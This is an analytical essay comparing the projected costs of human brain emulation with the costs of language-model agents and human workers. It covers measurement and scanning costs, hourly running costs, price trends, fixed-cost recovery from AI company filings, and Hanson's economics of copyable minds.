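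Responses over milliseconds are the easier part to model, because neuroscientists have tested equations for them for decades and can stimulate and record a living neuron many times. Zanichelli and colleagues add that experimenters often need to switch chosen neurons on or off as well as record passively, because many different model settings can reproduce the same activity.

Changes over hours or days are much harder to measure. Microscopes that work on living brains cannot show the molecules at every synapse, and the methods that can show them require fixed or swollen tissue. Researchers can see the state a neuron was in when it was fixed, but not what it would have done next. To find out what an hour of stimulation does, they must fix one group of neurons before the stimulation and a closely matched group afterwards, then compare the averages.

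A large programme would probably use human neurons grown from stem cells. Technicians would grow them in small wells for one to three months, stimulate them with light or electricity in a chosen chemical environment, wait for a set time, fix them and measure their molecules under a microscope. Each measurement would cover one type of neuron, one pattern of input and one delay, and would cost roughly $30–100 in culture materials and microscope time.

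A million measurements in a year would require about 60 microscopes, each taking half an hour per measurement, and five automated culture systems. The equipment would cost $20–40 million and the materials about $50 million, so the total is roughly $100 million. For larger programmes, both costs grow nearly in proportion:

| Measurements | Microscopes | Equipment | Materials | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
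| 1 million | 60 | $20–40 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $200–400 million | $500 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $2–4 billion | $3–5 billion | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 types of neuron, 100 patterns of input, 10 chemical environments and 10 delays mattered. Testing every combination once would take a million measurements. Repeating each test ten times to average out natural variation would take 10 million, and doing all of that for each of ten kinds of neighbouring cell would take 100 million. If many types of neuron follow the same rules, far fewer measurements would be enough.

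The experiments could also give the wrong answer, however many researchers run. Neurons in a dish have no body, no sleep and no normal sensory input, and they are only a few months old, so rules that fit them may not fit an adult brain. Researchers would need to check the rules in living animals, starting with small ones in which they can measure both the wiring and the activity of the same individual.

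Detailed computer simulation is an alternative to physical measurement, but it is currently more expensive. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues simulated about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, a bump on a neuron that receives a signal. Ten seconds of activity took about ten days on one supercomputer node. Simulating minutes or hours with more of the chemistry might cost $20,000 to $2 million per run, even with software rewritten for graphics processors. Because a simulation shows every molecule at every moment, one run might replace 10 to 100 physical measurements, which narrows the price gap but usually does not close it.

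### Costs for the species and costs for each person

Much of this spending would not need to be repeated to emulate a second person. Once researchers know how a type of human synapse changes, they can apply that rule to every brain that contains the synapse type. They can also reuse tracing software and what they learned from animals. Schons estimates that a convincing emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost around $100 million, and a first mouse emulation about $1 billion.

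| Expense | When somebody pays it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating a small animal | Once | $100 million or more |
| Emulating a mouse | Once | $1 billion |
| Learning the rules of human neurons | Mostly once | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Building the microscopes | Once, until they wear out | $1–4 billion (expansion) or about $100 billion (electron) |
| Preparing, imaging, storing and tracing one brain | For every person | About $1 billion plus storage and tracing, up to tens of billions |

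The lower figure in the last row assumes the faster expansion microscopes. If each costs $250,000 and lasts five years, 16,000 microscope-years cost $800 million in equipment, and technicians' work adds up to $150 million.

Some of the cost of learning the rules might recur with each new client. People carry different versions of the genes that build synapses, and some of these variants measurably affect thinking. If a new client's neurons required repeating a tenth of the measurements, that person's emulation would cost $10 million to $1 billion more.

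A failed scan would also be a loss to the person scanned, and a more serious one than the money. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later discover that they needed a molecule they had not labelled, they cannot go back and label it. A careful project would practise on several mice, and perhaps monkeys, before accepting a human volunteer.

Developers could avoid much of this by not copying a specific person. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people into a generic brain. Such a project could fill gaps in one scan with data from another and would not depend on a single irreplaceable brain. However, the emulation would have nobody's memories, and developers could not choose a person with proven skill or character to copy.

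## Market prices: an hour of language-model work against an hour of emulation

Even after the research and the scan are paid for, running an emulation would cost roughly $19,000 to $57,000 per subjective hour, assuming moderate pruning and late-2026 hardware rental prices. A language model can attempt an hour's worth of skilled work for a few dollars. If half its attempts fail and a person checks every one, each completed hour costs about $50. The emulation would therefore cost hundreds of times more than the AI, and about 100 to 300 times more than a well-paid person.

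### One task at list prices

AI companies publish prices per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $8 for input and $40 for output, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Cached input, which is text the model already processed in an earlier request, costs $0.40. Anthropic also charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Weaker models are much cheaper. GPT-6 Luna's output costs $0.50 per million tokens, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*.

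Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a file editor, has to fix a bug in a program that would take a skilled engineer two hours. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 turns. In each turn it writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and receives 1,000 tokens of tool results. (These token counts are invented.) Every turn requires the full history as input, so the agent rereads its earlier work 49 times.

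| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 3,332,000 | $0.40 | $1.33 |
| New input | 118,000 | $8 | $0.94 |
| Output | 50,000 | $40 | $2.00 |
| Total | 3,500,000 | | about $4.30 |

The attempt costs $2.15 per human-equivalent hour. Without the cache discount it would have cost about $30 in total.

The invented token counts give a realistic price. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $4.00 for Astra and $1.01 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on its main index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a similar estimate of $1 to $10 for a task that the older GPT-5 can do.

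List prices can also be used to estimate the cost of a model that writes continuously. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes a digital worker that produces 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 57.6 million tokens. At Astra's output price, that is $14.40 per clock hour. The blog treats input as almost free, but input makes up more than half the bill in the example above. A clock hour is also a poor measure of work done, since at that speed the agent in the example would generate all its text in just over eight minutes.

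Two models with the same list prices can have very different costs per task. OpenAI claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran Astra below its maximum reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at maximum. Much of the twentyfold difference probably comes from the number of tokens each model used.

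### The cost of measured runs

METR tests AI agents on tasks that it has also timed people doing. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates hourly costs from a METR chart of time horizon against spending, by dividing the price of an attempt by the number of hours a person would need for the same task.

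At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The price rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what an agent could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Half of these attempts fail, so a completed hour costs about twice as much.

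Ord suspects that the figures for OpenAI's models are several times too high, because METR estimated their prices from those of an older model. OpenAI also cut o3's list price by 80% in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*. If the chart did not include that cut, the $350 figure should be $70.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026 METR tested newer ones on a much harder job, making an already highly optimised program run faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human experts needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this estimate very uncertain. It allowed six AI models up to $10,000 per run and calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each, the spending beyond which human labour is better value. The horizons ranged from $0, meaning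 human labour was better value at any level of spending, to $3,300.

According to METR (2026), measuring agents in human time is appealing because if an agent's time horizon were the same for every kind of task, it would predict performance on new ones. But one AI bug fix cost $4, while a $10,000 run achieved less than engineers would have for the same money. This suggests that no single hourly price applies to all AI work.

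### Renting the hardware

A buyer could also rent processors and run a model directly. The LessWrong essay behind the $40,000 estimate for an emulation assumes that one copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) runs on 8 to 16 H100s. At $2.74 an hour for each H100, running the copy costs $22 to $44 an hour.

If those processors served one customer at 100 tokens a second, the output would cost $61 to $122 per million tokens. Astra's list price is only $40, and OpenAI presumably aims to profit at that price. Each copy therefore probably serves many customers at once, which spreads the cost of the hardware. With 30 simultaneous requests (an invented number), each would cost between $0.73 and $1.46 per clock hour.

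The essay calculates that the 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier model. If each copy handles 30 requests at once, the same hardware could support 37,500 to 75,000 agents. Emulations that learn would each need their own memory.

### Failed attempts and human checking

The $2.15 in the worked example assumes that the agent succeeds the first time and that nobody has to make sure. If a run costs $a$, checking it costs $v$, the chance of success is $p$ and the task would take a person $t$ hours, then repeated attempts cost, on average,

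$$\text{cost per completed human-equivalent hour} = \frac{a+v}{p \times t}$$

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, and an engineer who costs $200 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt. The cost is then ($4.30 + $50) / (0.5 × 2), or about $54 per completed hour, 92% of which is for checking. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a forum post, likewise argues that human verification is the main cost of complex tasks.

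The formula assumes that the checker notices every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that fails at a task once may well fail again. If the engineer instead takes over after one failed attempt, the average cost is $127 per human-equivalent hour, still below the $200 cost without AI.

Long tasks make the AI side more expensive. *Agent economics*, an earlier calculation on the same forum, uses Ord's half-life model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing at each step. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. If the price of an attempt grows in proportion to its length and checking is free, the cost per completed hour is

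$$\$2.15 \times 2^{t/T}$$

where $T$ is the agent's time horizon. This passes the engineer's $200 when the task is about 6.5 times as long as the horizon, and passes the emulation's $19,000 at about 13 times. The later post considers a model in which the risk of failure changes during a run, and finds that costs rise more gently but still become prohibitive.

For any task people can do, the human wage caps what an employer needs to spend, however unreliable the AI is. No employer would pay for thousands of failed AI attempts when a person could do the job for $200 an hour.

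### Whether AI work is getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source | What the estimate follows | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | Cost of a fixed coding score | 64-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cost of completing tasks at a fixed level | 13-fold |
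| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at a fixed level of capability | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token of the same model | 1.07-fold |

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the cost of running models on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the token price at the time. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. On difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. They attribute a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

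Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. The two trends are compatible. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, argues that an existing ability quickly becomes cheap, but that models often reach new abilities by writing much longer outputs, which every user has to pay for. Ord also found that agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, although he had data on only a few models and did not plot cost against release date.

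Prices moved in both directions in 2026. Running the Artificial Analysis index on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, twice as much as on Opus 4.8, for a score 5.7% higher, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Opus 4.7 had cost 30–40% more per task than Opus 4.6, although the token price was the same, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. But in November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra for $1.01 per task instead of $6.24, a sixfold fall in under three months, though on only one index.

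Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gives a more cautious estimate, that the price per token at a fixed capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the scale gave falls of roughly 29% to 59%. In the main estimate, the whole decline took place in 2025, with no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

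Zhu's data do not establish a decline in the price per completed task. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in mid-2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest at their level. Zhu says these data cannot test Epoch AI's result.

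Even within Zhu's data, the estimated price decline depends heavily on which models and months are included. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, the price fell about sevenfold in a year, or 21-fold when models are weighted by usage. A buyer who needs a fixed level of ability and switches to the cheapest model that has it has probably seen prices fall several-fold a year, though a buyer who always chooses the best model may have seen their bill rise.

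### Ratios from 40 to a million

The LessWrong essay compares emulation with its alternatives in several ways, and the resulting ratios differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The table adds versions of these comparisons that use the higher rents and lower running speeds calculated earlier.

| Comparison | Emulation | Alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay: senior worker | $8,000–40,000 an hour | $200 an hour | 40–200 |
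| Essay: copies of a model on the same chips | 1 | 1,250–2,500 | 1,250–2,500 |
| Essay: 2,000-word document | $160,000 for four hours | 12 cents | 1.3 million |
| Recalculated: senior worker | $19,000–57,000 an hour | $200 an hour | 95–285 |
| Recalculated: AI with retries and checking | $19,000–57,000 an hour | $54 an hour | 350–1,050 |
| Recalculated: AI with neither | $19,000–57,000 an hour | $2.15 an hour | 8,800–26,500 |

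The ratio of a million is the least fair comparison because it includes only the cost of the finished document's 3,000 tokens, priced here at Astra's $40 per million tokens. It leaves out any reading, reasoning, failed drafts or checking. Language models are also unusually fast, compared with people, at writing short documents. If an expert spent half an hour checking the document, its cost would rise to about $100 and the ratio would fall to 1,600.

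Counting copies on the same chips shows how much hardware an emulation uses, but not how much useful work the copies do. The comparison with a senior worker is the fairest for general use, because it compares an hour of one skilled person's work with an hour of another's. It still favors emulation, since it assumes the copy works as well as the original. The essay's lower figure of 40 also depends on running the emulation at five times human speed, and memory bandwidth is probably too low for that on a machine of that size.

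Where AI can do the job, the ratio of 350 to 1,050 is more relevant. The emulation's work might need checking too, but at these prices that would hardly change the ratio. Where AI cannot do the job, an employer can still hire a person, so emulation is at least about 95 times too expensive. AI still cannot do many jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

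The ratios matter less for work that requires a particular person, or several copies of that person. Speed is a weaker reason to pay for an emulation, because Anthropic sells a version of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, and a customer can divide work among many agents. Business Today reports that Anthropic had Fable coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. If 1,000 agents had each written 100 tokens a second throughout, their output would have cost about $2.8 million at list prices. The same money would rent an emulation's hardware for 40 hours.

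### How long parity would take

If an emulation costs $R$ times as much as its rival and its cost falls by a factor of $g$ each year while the rival's price stays the same, it reaches parity after

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

From the supercomputer Roadrunner in 2008 to El Capitan in 2024, computing speed per dollar rose 290-fold, or 42% a year.

Memory is a better guide, because it determines how many chips an emulation needs. At Nebius's rental prices, a gigabyte of memory costs about 40% less on a B300 than on an H100, which is about three years older. That implies the price falls by a factor of only 1.19 a year, although two prices from a single company are weak evidence.

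| Starting ratio to a $200 wage | Years at 1.42 a year | Years at 1.19 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (essay, five times human speed) | 10 | 21 |
| 95 (recalculated, fastest case) | 13 | 26 |
| 200 (essay, human speed) | 15 | 30 |
| 285 (recalculated, slowest case) | 16 | 32 |

If hardware prices followed these trends, the cost of running an emulation would therefore match a senior worker's wage between the late 2030s and the late 2050s. Prices departed from the trends in 2026, when rents for existing chips rose. More hopefully, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity measure accounts for memory as well as arithmetic, but not price.

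Parity with AI would be harder to reach, because cheaper chips reduce the cost of both products while better algorithms reduce the cost of AI further. If the price of a fixed AI ability falls fivefold a year and emulation costs fall by a factor of 1.42, the gap grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. With Zhu's main estimate it grows by 17% a year, and even with the slowest it stays about the same. Closing the gap would require rapid improvements in emulation software, mainly by finding parts of the brain model to simplify or leave out.

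Human checking could slow the fall in the cost of AI work. In the worked example, $50 of the $54 pays for an engineer's time, which better chips don't make cheaper. If that cost never changed, an emulation could match the cost of checked AI work in 17 to 20 years, assuming hardware improves at the faster rate. But AI companies are trying to make their models more reliable, and some checking can be automated.

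### If $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough

All of these ratios assume a detailed model of neurons and synapses. Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain's abilities, though not necessarily to emulate a particular brain. If an emulation needed only that much, the 15 H100s for its arithmetic would cost about $41 an hour. That is about a fifth of the cost of a senior worker and less than the $54 for checked AI work. The AI would still be cheaper on tasks that it does reliably and that need little checking.

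Renting 73 H100s costs $200 an hour and provides about $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s under ideal conditions. An emulation that needs less than this would undercut the human wage, counting only the cost of arithmetic. To undercut AI at $54 an hour, it would have to run on less than about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and to undercut AI at $2.15 an hour, on less than about $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s.

Memory could prevent this reversal. Those 73 processors could store only about a quarter of a bit per synapse. Storing one byte per synapse would take 2,100 H100s, which cost about $5,800 an hour, so an emulation on them would have to run at 29 times human speed to match a worker paid $200 an hour. Using slower server memory instead would cost about $710 an hour, still more than the wage. About 30 frozen copies of one person could share the H100s and a single set of synapses, which would bring the cost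 of each copy below $200 an hour.

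## Cost accounts: what is paid once and what is paid for every copy

The emulation prices so far cover only the rent for hardware. Whoever builds an emulation also has to recover the cost of the research and the scan, just as an AI company has to recover what it spends on developing models. With fixed cost $F$, total hours worked $H$ and marginal cost $m$, the earlier formula for the cost of a human-equivalent hour becomes

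$$\text{average cost per hour} = \frac{F}{H} + m$$

The fixed cost per hour equals the marginal cost when $H = F/m$. At that point, the owner has spent as much on running the copies as on creating the first one. Selling more hours lowers the average cost quickly before that point and very little far beyond it.

### A worked example

Suppose an emulation costs $10 billion to create and $40,000 an hour to run, about the rent for 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. The creation cost, averaged over all hours run, falls below the hourly running cost after 250,000 hours, which 29 copies running day and night at human speed would complete within a year. A language model that costs $5 billion to develop and $5 an hour to run reaches the same point after a billion hours, or a year's work by 500,000 people at 2,000 hours each. If the emulation cost only $2 an hour to run, it would reach that point after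 5 billion hours.

| Hours worked by all copies | Emulation at $40,000 an hour | Language model at $5 an hour | Emulation at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $80,000 | $20,005 | $40,002 |
| 50 million | $40,200 | $105 | $202 |
| 1 billion | $40,010 | $10 | $12 |
| 5 billion | $40,002 | $6 | $4 |

The first emulation would cost at least $40,000 an hour however many hours were sold, so even a free scan would not make it competitive. The $2 emulation would undercut a $200 wage after about 51 million hours and the language model after about 1.7 billion. For general office work, reducing running costs therefore matters far more than reducing the cost of scanning, at least until running costs have fallen a long way. The exception is a single emulation kept for study, whose fixed cost would be $1 million an hour if it worked for 10,000 hours.

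### The fixed cost of a frontier model

The final training run, which produces the released weights, is a small part of a language model's fixed cost. Developers also run smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they went public.

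To price a final run, Denain and Wu use the formula

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations in the run}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{hourly rent per chip}$$

where utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that the chip achieves. For a run of $10^{26}$ operations (an invented size), 25% utilisation and a rent of $2 give about $225 million. Denain and Wu allow utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training and rents of $1.50 to $3, which would put the same run anywhere between $120 million and $560 million.

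The OpenAI total is also uncertain. In another analysis, Epoch AI uses $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research in 2024, but warns that these numbers come from projections by the news site The Information. Spending has grown since then. OpenAI's R&D cost $19 billion in 2025, out of total spending of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026). R&D totals normally include salaries and data as well as computing, and the leaked figures do not separate them.

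Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives more detail about its costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the $8.95 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and serving free users cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

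Staff and other costs can only be estimated indirectly. Anthropic's revenue for those six months was $16.29 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting the cost of serving customers and $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partners' fees leaves about $11.4 billion. Computing accounts for $5.93 billion of that, and the remaining $5.5 billion or so paid for staff, data, administration and other expenses. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The $5.5 billion is roughly $1 million per employee for half a year, so it probably includes much more than salaries.

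If all of the $11.4 billion counts as fixed cost, Anthropic would have spent the worked example's $5 billion in less than three months. Outsiders cannot tell how much went into any one model, because Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and serving. If final runs still took about a tenth of R&D computing, they would have cost Anthropic about $600 million in that half-year for all its models together, but that share comes from a different company two years earlier.

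Anthropic's fixed cost per hour was still well above its marginal cost. It spent 2.5 times as much on R&D computing as on serving paying customers, up from 1.2 times a year earlier. With the other fixed costs included, the ratio was nearly five. More customers should lower this ratio, but Anthropic's R&D spending grew faster than the computing needed to serve them.

AI list prices already help cover these fixed costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. If the same margin applied to the bug-fixing agent that costs $2.15 per human-equivalent hour at list prices, the computing would cost about 32 cents per hour. The emulation's hourly price includes nothing for its maker's research, so a direct comparison of the two prices favours emulation.

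### Why one more conversation is cheap

A chip serving 30 users at the same time can read each of a language model's weights once and apply it to all 30 conversations. Engineers call this batch processing.

Suppose a model has a terabyte of weights, uses all of them for every token and runs on 16 H100s. Together the chips read about 48 terabytes per second, so they can go through the weights at most 48 times a second. A single user would get 48 tokens a second, and at $2.74 per processor-hour a million tokens would cost about $254. With 30 users at once, the same amount of reading produces 1,440 tokens a second, and the cost falls to about $8.50 per million tokens.

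Each conversation also needs its own memory for intermediate results from the text already processed. The weights leave 280 gigabytes free on the 16 chips, or about 9 gigabytes for each of 30 users. The company can keep adding users at little extra cost until this memory runs out or the chips can't do arithmetic any faster.

Nobody has run several copies of a human emulation, so any estimate of how much hardware they could share in this way rests on reasoning. If copies share $S$ bytes and each needs $P$ private bytes, then $N$ copies need $S/N + P$ bytes each. Almost all of a learning emulation's data is private. Frozen copies can share nearly all their data if they use the simplest synapse model, but detailed synapse models also have three variables that track recent activity and differ from copy to copy.

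| Software | Memory for one copy alone | Memory per copy when 30 run together |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in the example | 1 terabyte | 0.04 terabytes |
| Frozen emulation, simple synapses | 171 terabytes | 7 terabytes |
| Frozen emulation, detailed synapses | 2,700 terabytes | 2,100 terabytes |
| Learning emulation, detailed synapses | 5,000 terabytes | 5,000 terabytes |

The table assumes one byte per simple synapse, 16 bytes for each neuron's changing state in the simple model, and four equal-sized numbers per detailed synapse. It leaves out pruning. Freezing a detailed emulation saves memory mainly by removing the data needed for learning. Sharing between copies saves only about another quarter.

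Copies that share stored synapses would still do most of their reading separately. All the conversations in the example need every weight at every step, but copies of a person who are thinking about different things fire different neurons at different times. If neurons fire once per second and time steps last 0.1 milliseconds, the same neuron in another copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing in the same step. With 30 copies, a synapse read for one copy would be useful to another only about 0.3% of the time. Grouping spikes over a whole millisecond would raise this to about 3%. Sharing could therefore make storage much cheaper for simple frozen emulations while leaving memory bandwidth as a limit.

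Copies of the same person would start out identical, so an owner could store one complete brain and, for each copy, only the synapses that changed as it learned. This might work well on the first day. How long it keeps saving storage depends on how many synapses change during ordinary experience, and an emulation might need to record very small changes throughout the brain. The owner could restore every copy to the saved state each night, but they would lose what they had learned that day.

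### How long the product lasts

AI companies have little time to recover the cost of a particular model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A model would have to do the work of 3 million full-time employees to reach a billion hours in two months. But developers can reuse experiments, data and software in the next model, so replacing a model does not waste everything spent on it. For closely related versions such as Fable 5.1 and 5.2, it makes more sense to compare a company's total R&D spending with the hours that all its models work.

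AI companies cannot easily stop developing new models and keep earning money from an old one. Epoch AI found that models anyone can download tend to match frontier capabilities within a year, so it is hard for a company to keep an advantage without improving its models.

Anthropic has nevertheless come close to paying for its research out of current revenue. In the first half of 2026, it had about $10.7 billion left after paying for serving, marketing and partners' fees, and its other costs were $11.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. OpenAI was further from covering its costs in 2025, when it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

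An emulation project would earn most of its income only after it had a working emulation. It might sell microscopes or brain-mapping services before then, but it could not sell a weaker human emulation every few months to pay for the next. If it borrowed $1 billion a year for ten years at 10% interest, it would owe about $16 billion before the first copy did any work.

A finished emulation might stay useful for longer than a language model. Its basic design would not change, and if its synapses could change, it would learn on the job, as an employee does. Its owner could also train one copy in a new field and duplicate it. A hundred copies running continuously at human speed would work 876,000 hours a year. Recovering $10 billion from them in one year would add about $11,400 to the cost of each hour, and recovering it over ten years would add about $1,140. If a copy costs $40,000 an hour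 to run, the longer life reduces the average hourly cost by only 20%. If it costs $2 an hour to run, the reduction is 90%, but a hundred copies would still be far too few to make the product cheap.

An emulation that can learn might still become obsolete. If AI keeps getting cheaper at a skill, the emulation's work in that field loses value however well it does the job, so it would have to keep moving to work that AI does badly. A frozen emulation could not learn new work, and its knowledge would end at the date of the scan. Better scanning methods would also make old scans less attractive. Better software could extend their life by running them more cheaply or accurately, provided the original images contained the necessary information.

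### When running costs become fixed

Hardware rent is a marginal cost only if the owner can stop paying when there is no work. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging demand growth by one year could bankrupt the company.

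More flexible contracts cost more. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its $9.9 billion computing bill, and said this capacity was significantly more expensive than capacity under multiyear agreements. An emulation's owner would also have to choose between short and long contracts. A one-year contract for 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour costs $350 million, even if the emulation has only a few weeks of work to do. An AI company can switch idle chips to another customer in moments, whereas an emulation's owner would first have to save several petabytes of brain data and reload them later.

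### Who pays for the first human scan

Denain and Wu suggest that a company that learns from the leaders which ideas work could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. It should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its R&D budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

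The first emulation project could face the same problem. Rivals could reuse most of its research and would then pay mainly for a scan of their own. Suppose the pioneer spends $7 billion on research that others can copy and $3 billion on the scan, while a follower pays only for a scan. (These figures are invented.) If both have marginal cost $m$, their emulations are equally good and either could supply the whole market of $H$ hours, a follower can cover its costs at any price above

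$$m + \frac{\$3 \text{ billion}}{H}$$

The pioneer must charge no more than this price to keep followers out. Over $H$ hours it recovers at most $3 billion of its $10 billion, so it loses at least $7 billion. An investor who expects this will wait for someone else to go first.

Patents or secrecy could delay the followers. The pioneer could also charge more if customers wanted the particular person it had scanned, since nobody can repeat a scan that destroyed the brain. But the pioneer would lose this protection if somebody stole the file, because the thief would have the same person without paying for the research or the scan.

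Funding for emulation research is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, raising $10 billion would take more than 300 years. Anthropic spends about $10 billion on computing every three months, so a large AI company could afford the project, but it would have few customers at $40,000 an hour. A government or charity that wanted emulation for safety or medical research could pay for the shared work without recovering the money, and could publish its methods so that others did not have to repeat them. In the example, each later developer would still have to recover $3 billion for a scan, plus $40,000 for every hour that a copy ran.

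## Economic models: copyable minds with and without cheaper AI rivals

At $40,000 an hour, emulations would have little effect on the economy. But the economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that if running a copy of a skilled worker costs less than the worker's wage, copying will push wages down to the cost of the hardware and make the economy grow many times faster. Most of his reasoning applies to any software that can do a person's job, so a cheaper engineered AI would have the same effects and leave emulations with little of the work.

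### Copying until wages reach the cost of a copy

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers a contract lawyer who has become an emulation, which Hanson calls an "upload". Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She might well agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can borrow money for the computer it needs to run on and repay the loan from its wages. It needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once.

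Each copy of an emulated contract lawyer adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers what they can charge. Copying stays worthwhile until fees cover only the hardware and the lowest standard of living that any capable lawyer will accept. Most emulations might refuse to make copies on those terms, but a few willing ones are enough to push fees down to that level, provided they cannot agree to limit their numbers.

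The copies would come from very few people. As an invented example, suppose hardware costs $20 an hour, and one emulated lawyer drafts four contracts an hour while another drafts three. The faster lawyer covers her hardware costs at $5 per contract and the slower one at $6.67. Once copies of the faster lawyer have pushed the price down to $5, running the slower one loses money. Hanson imagines billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations filling almost every kind of job. But he allows that a large family of near-identical minds may do badly at creative work, and that early emulations without good bodies would replace programmers sooner than janitors.

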